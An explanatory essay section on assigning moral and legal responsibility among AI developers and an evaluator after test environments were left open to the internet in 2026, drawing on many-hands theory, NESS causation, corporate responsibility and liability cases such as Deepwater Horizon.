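Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July. Under this plan, the other developers would have known about them by 26 July, three days before OpenAI actually did. The public would have had a count of incidents by 23 August, nearly four weeks before Google's confirmation, although it would have missed the incident Anthropic disclosed in September. The plan would not have changed anything in the months before 24 July.

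The trigger has to be a fact that anyone can check, such as "the environment could reach the internet". A plan that applied only to "serious incidents" would leave much more room for argument. Google could have argued that its breaches caused no damage, and Irregular could have argued that there was only one incident to report. Developers have already defended narrow readings of their own safety frameworks, and they would probably read a registered plan as narrowly.

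A registry also depends on someone having foreseen the event. Before July 2026 the companies might have written plans for a stolen model or a dangerous new capability, but not for a mistake at an evaluator. Broad triggers would help, such as any discovery that a safeguard shared with another organisation does not work. But a plan that applies to many minor faults could produce so many reports that the people receiving them overlook an important one.

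Rehearsals would be a good way to test whether a registered plan works. The organisers could tell one evaluator that a fictional fault had appeared in its environment, then measure how long it took every client to hear about it and produce a list of affected runs. The exercise would be cheap and would not require a real breach. It would also test whether the people named in the plan know what to do, which is the part of Mengesha's proposal that a written registry leaves uncertain.

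## Who is responsible when many contribute

After the breaches of 2026, each developer could blame Irregular, whose test environment had an open internet connection, and Irregular could blame its clients, who had not checked it either. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases among government officials, which he called the problem of many hands. He thought that the usual answers, blaming whoever is in charge or everyone as a group, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether they had acted knowingly and freely.

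Later philosophers defined the problem more narrowly. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a morally troubling gap in the distribution of responsibility. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a 2015 book by van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart limits it to outcomes for which a group can reasonably be held responsible but none of its members can. By this definition, a case in which six people are clearly at fault is not a problem of many hands, even if investigators take years to identify them. Anyone who claims that there is a gap therefore needs to check first whether any contributor can reasonably be held responsible.

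### Causation when no one's restraint would have helped

Suppose three developers sell AI agents that trade shares, and each limits how fast its agents can sell. The market can withstand one developer removing its limit, but it crashes if two or more do. All three remove their limits to please their customers, and the market crashes.

The usual legal test of causation is the "but for" test, under which a defendant's action caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If A had kept its limit, B and C would still have crashed the market. The same is true of B and C, so under this test none of the three caused the crash.

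Lawyers and philosophers have proposed another test for such cases, called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that an event is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. A's and B's removals together were enough for a crash, but B's alone was not, so A's removal was a cause. The same argument works for B and C. If C had kept its limit, however, it would not have been a cause, because no sufficient set would have needed anything C did.

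Courts in the English-speaking world hold defendants liable when any two of three actions would have caused the harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But when defendants failed to act, or removed a protection, such as by stopping a lifeguard from reaching a swimmer, courts mostly find no liability if the harm would have happened anyway. This could matter a great deal to AI developers, because many safety lapses consist of skipping a test or switching off a filter. A's lawyers would say that A merely removed a limit, while the investors' lawyers would say that A released agents that dumped shares. The outcome might depend on which description the court preferred.

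The distinction seems less important morally. The philosophy paper *Being implicated* gives the example of three passers-by who each ignore a man trapped under a beam that any two of them could have lifted. None could have saved him alone, yet it seems fitting to be indignant at all three over his death.

A might also say that if it had kept its limit, someone else would have caused the crash. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that this excuse would be equally valid for B and C, so nobody would be responsible. The law does sometimes spare a defendant whose victim would have suffered the same injury anyway. But Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, say this exception applies when nobody was responsible for the other cause, as might be true of a storm. A competitor's negligence would not qualify, so a developer that drops a safeguard because a competitor has dropped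 it should be cautious about relying on this defence.

### A reasonable chance to stay out

Causing harm is not enough for blame. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, set three conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome:

- **Agency.** The person made the choice autonomously, which requires the ability to plan and to tell right from wrong.
- **Causal contribution.** The person's conduct was a cause of the outcome by the NESS test.
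- **Avoidance.** The person had a reasonable opportunity to do something else.

According to a later paper by Braham and van Hees, *Voids or Fragmentation*, the third condition is met if the person could have made it less likely that their own conduct would be one of the causes of the harm, even if they could not have prevented it. Suppose A expects each of its two rivals to remove its limit with a probability of 80%, independently of the other. If A removes its own limit, there is a 96% chance that at least one rival will too, which would make A a cause of the crash. If A keeps its limit, it cannot be a cause, although there is still a 64% chance that both rivals will remove theirs and crash the market. A can therefore avoid contributing to a crash even though it cannot guarantee that there won't be one. Its choice also matters more than judging by the "but for" test afterwards would suggest,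 because removing the limit raises the chance of a crash from 64% to 96%.

Whether keeping the limit was a reasonable option depends on what the developer would have lost by keeping it. Braham and van Hees give the example of a bank teller who is not responsible for a robbery because they could have stopped it only by seriously risking their life. A developer that would have lost 2% of its customers has no such excuse. One that would have gone bankrupt has a better excuse, but it might still have had other choices, such as selling the agents only to small investors or telling its rivals and the stock exchange before removing the limit. Thompson compares such cases with Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain did not choose these alternatives but is still responsible for choosing between them. Braham and van Hees do not specify a standard of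 reasonableness, so their theory does not determine how much commercial loss a company should accept for safety.

Sometimes nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, which Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void. In their example, two friends have agreed to meet but forgot to choose between two equally likely places. They go to different ones, and neither could have done anything to make a meeting more likely. Two developers that had to choose a format for urgent warnings without consulting each other would be in the same position if their systems were incompatible. But if they had months to agree on a format, the void covers only the final choice, and they may well be responsible for never having discussed it.

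Braham and van Hees also prove that a large class of decision procedures in which no one person can dictate the result can guarantee against voids only if different people are sometimes responsible for different features of the same outcome. Frontier developers have no common boss, so an investigator who looks for one party to answer for everything may not find one. It is more promising to ask separately who opened a connection, who should have tested it and who should have warned the other clients.

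### Companies, industries and the people in them

A, B and C are companies, and philosophers disagree about whether a company can be morally responsible. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* (Giubilini and Levy, 2018) describes both sides. Peter French, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation with its own rules and decision procedures is an agent, because it remains the same organisation when its members change. Individualists reply that only people bear responsibility. J. Angelo Corlett argues that blaming Exxon for an oil spill is shorthand for blaming certain directors and senior managers.

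Pettit's best argument involves decisions that every member of a group opposes. Suppose a developer's safety committee may release a model only if the tests were valid, the filters work and the monitoring is ready. Its three members vote on each question separately:

| | Tests valid? | Filters work? | Monitoring ready? | Own view of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
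| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release |

Pettit would say that the committee is responsible for the release but none of its members is. He worries that people could organise themselves in this way to escape blame. Braham and van Hees think he is too quick to conclude that no member is responsible, and the example supports them. Each question passed by two votes to one, so every yes vote was necessary for the release and all three members contributed to it. If they saw the result before the model was released, each could also have objected. If the result took effect automatically, Pettit's case is stronger, though whoever designed the procedure might be to blame. A final vote on the release itself would have prevented the problem.

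Neither side gives much support to blaming the AI industry as a whole. The developers have no constitution or voting procedure that would make them a single agent in Pettit's sense. Giubilini and Levy argue that responsibility is collective only when people act jointly. If they are right, companies that negotiated a weak testing standard together might be collectively responsible for it, but A, B and C would not be collectively responsible for removing their limits, because each did so separately.

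In practice, it matters less to settle this dispute than to avoid relying on only one kind of responsibility. Thompson notes that society can fine an organisation whether or not it is a moral agent, and that its members will bear the consequences either way. A fine on the company can compensate victims whom no employee could afford to pay. But if nobody asks who made the decisions, the company may pay the fine and leave the same manager with the same incentives.

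### Duties to prevent the next failure

Van de Poel and his coauthors distinguish backward-looking responsibility, such as blame and liability, from forward-looking responsibility, such as an obligation to bring something about. A developer might be blameless for relying on a method that every specialist considered sound, but once the method has failed, the developer still has a duty to help find a better one.

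Their book calls a group an "occasional collection" if it has no common aim but can reasonably be expected to organise itself to prevent harm. Frontier developers seem to fit this description well, because they already have an industry group and have promised to meet regularly. If A, B and C each say that they had no way of knowing what the others planned, the best response is that they should create one, such as a body that each must notify before it removes a trading limit.

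A duty shared by several developers is easy to neglect, because each can wait for another to begin. Thompson proposes naming particular people to oversee the shared arrangement, so that everyone knows whom to blame if it later fails. These overseers must be independent and know the organisations well, but the people who know most about an industry tend to come from it. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one US agency both promoted offshore drilling and regulated its safety, and the government later split it up. Thompson also favours citizens' councils like the one set up after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, whose members may be more willing to challenge experts. He admits that this adds more people to a problem caused by having too many involved, but each new body's only task would be oversight.

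Developers who keep neglecting a duty eventually deserve blame for it. In July 2026 they had some excuse for having no agreed way to count breaches at several companies, because they had little experience of such incidents. They would have much less excuse for still lacking one in a similar incident in 2027.

### How courts divide the bill

Blame does not have to add up to 100%. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of two assassins who each fire a bullet that would have killed the mayor, and who are both fully responsible for the death. But it notes that people tend to hold one party less responsible once they have found another to blame. This tendency may have distorted the disciplinary cases after the Black Hawk shootdown, where one officer's faults repeatedly counted in another's favour.

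Compensation is different, because a victim who loses $10 million should receive $10 million only once. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full amount from any responsible party, which can then usually seek a contribution from the others. Apportionment assigns each party a share of the liability based on its degree of fault and sometimes on how much it contributed to the harm. The two can be combined, and the difference between them matters most when one party cannot pay.

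A court might assign 60% of a $10 million loss to a small evaluator that has only $1 million, and 40% to a large developer. If each owes only its own share, the victim receives $1 million from the evaluator and $4 million from the developer, and bears the other $5 million. Under joint and several liability, the developer must also cover the evaluator's $5 million shortfall, so it pays $9 million. This gives the developer a strong reason to check an evaluator's work and insurance before hiring it, though it may seem harsh.

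#### Deepwater Horizon

The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had cemented the well. A national commission traced the blowout to mistakes by all three. Thompson recounts that managers had approved riskier pipes and casings than company standards allowed, that Halliburton's cementing procedure had known flaws, and that Transocean had skipped a certification that might have caught faulty equipment. Many of the decisions saved time and money.

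In September 2014 the federal judge Carl Barbier ruled that BP had been grossly negligent and that Transocean and Halliburton had been negligent. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. The ruling shows that companies can be held responsible for an accident even when it has many causes. BP's much worse conduct may help explain why Halliburton's share was small, but it did not clear Halliburton of fault.

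The percentages are judgements, and another judge might have assigned BP 60% or 75%. They add up to 100% without the regulator, although the commission had found that the agency missed many opportunities to improve safety. A court's division of fault among companies therefore does not settle how much moral responsibility others bear. Dividing the fault also took more than four years and a very large investigation. Courts may struggle to do the same for an AI incident unless developers and evaluators keep records of who chose each setting.

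### Liability proposals for frontier AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary safety standards may already matter in US courts, even though no regulator enforces them. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and a court can use a published standard to help decide what is reasonable. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat had no working radio receiver, which was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost, even though many similar boats had none either.

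This principle could discourage developers from weakening their safety commitments together. If five developers all stop running an inexpensive test, none can be sure that pointing to the other four will work as a defense. However, US courts often rely on industry custom, so a weak standard might still protect the companies that follow it. The threat of liability is strongest for inexpensive precautions against obvious dangers, and much weaker when experts disagree about what a test can show.

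Kierans and colleagues also draw on nuclear law, under which operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate. They would like AI companies to be similarly responsible for misuse of their systems. This would be an important change from ordinary law, where a deliberate crime by someone else often ends a defendant's liability. A developer that guarded a dangerous model poorly would still be liable for harm caused by someone who stole it.

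Kierans and colleagues' most ambitious suggestion follows the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. A federal body would certify AI developers' safety practices, and a cap on liability would encourage companies to seek certification. The cap would not limit the harm itself, as they acknowledge, so victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above it. Certifying every developer through one body would also risk common-cause failure. A cap would be easier to defend if developers lost it when they hid an incident or ignored a certifier's warning.

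It is uncertain whether new liability rules will pass. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, proposed in 2026, would require embedded evaluators, which could affect liability indirectly. A written warning from an evaluator would be strong evidence that a developer knew about a danger, but this could also tempt developers to discourage evaluators from putting warnings in writing.

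### When "the system failed" is an excuse

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 said that it did not aim to assign individual blame. Its report contained sentences such as "Information was not shared", which did not identify who should have shared it. Thompson objects that readers of such sentences cannot tell which job to redesign, or whether an official ignored a warning or had no power to act on it. One of the commission's chairs later defended the approach on political grounds, saying that a list of culprits would have split the commission and destroyed its credibility.

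The more common defence of blameless reviews is that people hide mistakes if they expect punishment. This seems plausible, especially when a report could lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. For example, fear of charges may have influenced the changing accounts of the F-15 pilots who shot down the Black Hawks. But a promise of complete confidentiality would also have protected the companies that hid fire test results before Grenfell, and fear of blame was hardly why they hid them.

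To keep much of the benefit of both approaches, Thompson suggests that investigators find out who made each decision and what alternatives that person had, even if they do not publish names or punish anyone. They can then distinguish a careless decision from a badly designed job. It also makes sense to treat the person who reports a mistake differently from the company that profits from concealing it. An engineer could be protected from dismissal for honestly reporting a mistake, while the company would still have to compensate the victims.

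#### Applying both arguments to Irregular

In the trading example, A, B and C could each say that their restraint alone would not have helped. Anthropic and Irregular cannot say the same of Anthropic's breaches during Irregular's tests, because either company could have prevented them by testing the connection and closing it. Each company's failure to check was therefore a cause even by the ordinary "but for" test. The check would have taken little effort, and neither company needed to foresee this particular fault. Thompson's standard for executives is whether they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, and a misconfigured network is one of the most familiar mistakes in computing.

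Both companies therefore bear some responsibility, and blaming only the system would be too generous to them. How much each bears depends partly on who had agreed to seal the environment, which their unpublished contract might show. The same reasoning probably applies to OpenAI, Meta and Google, but less is known about what they checked. Irregular contributed to the breaches at all four developers, while each developer contributed mainly to its own. The system is a more convincing explanation for what happened afterwards, since nobody had the job of counting the breaches across all four.

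The worry that penalties discourage reporting is also partly justified here. Anthropic disclosed the most incidents after searching its own records, while Google said nothing about its breaches until a newspaper reported them. If penalties depended only on the number of breaches a company admitted, Anthropic might be penalised most and a developer that barely searched might be penalised least. It would be better to penalise companies for failing to test the connection and for unreasonably delaying reports of a breach, and to reduce the penalty for those that search thoroughly.

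Irregular's statement that internet access was "unintentionally made available" has the same weakness as the sentences Thompson criticises. Without naming an employee, Irregular could have said whose job included opening the connection, whose included testing it, and whether anyone had both jobs. That would have given its clients something specific to change and helped a court or an insurer decide whether the fault lay mainly in one person's mistake, in Irregular's procedures or in a task that neither side had assigned.
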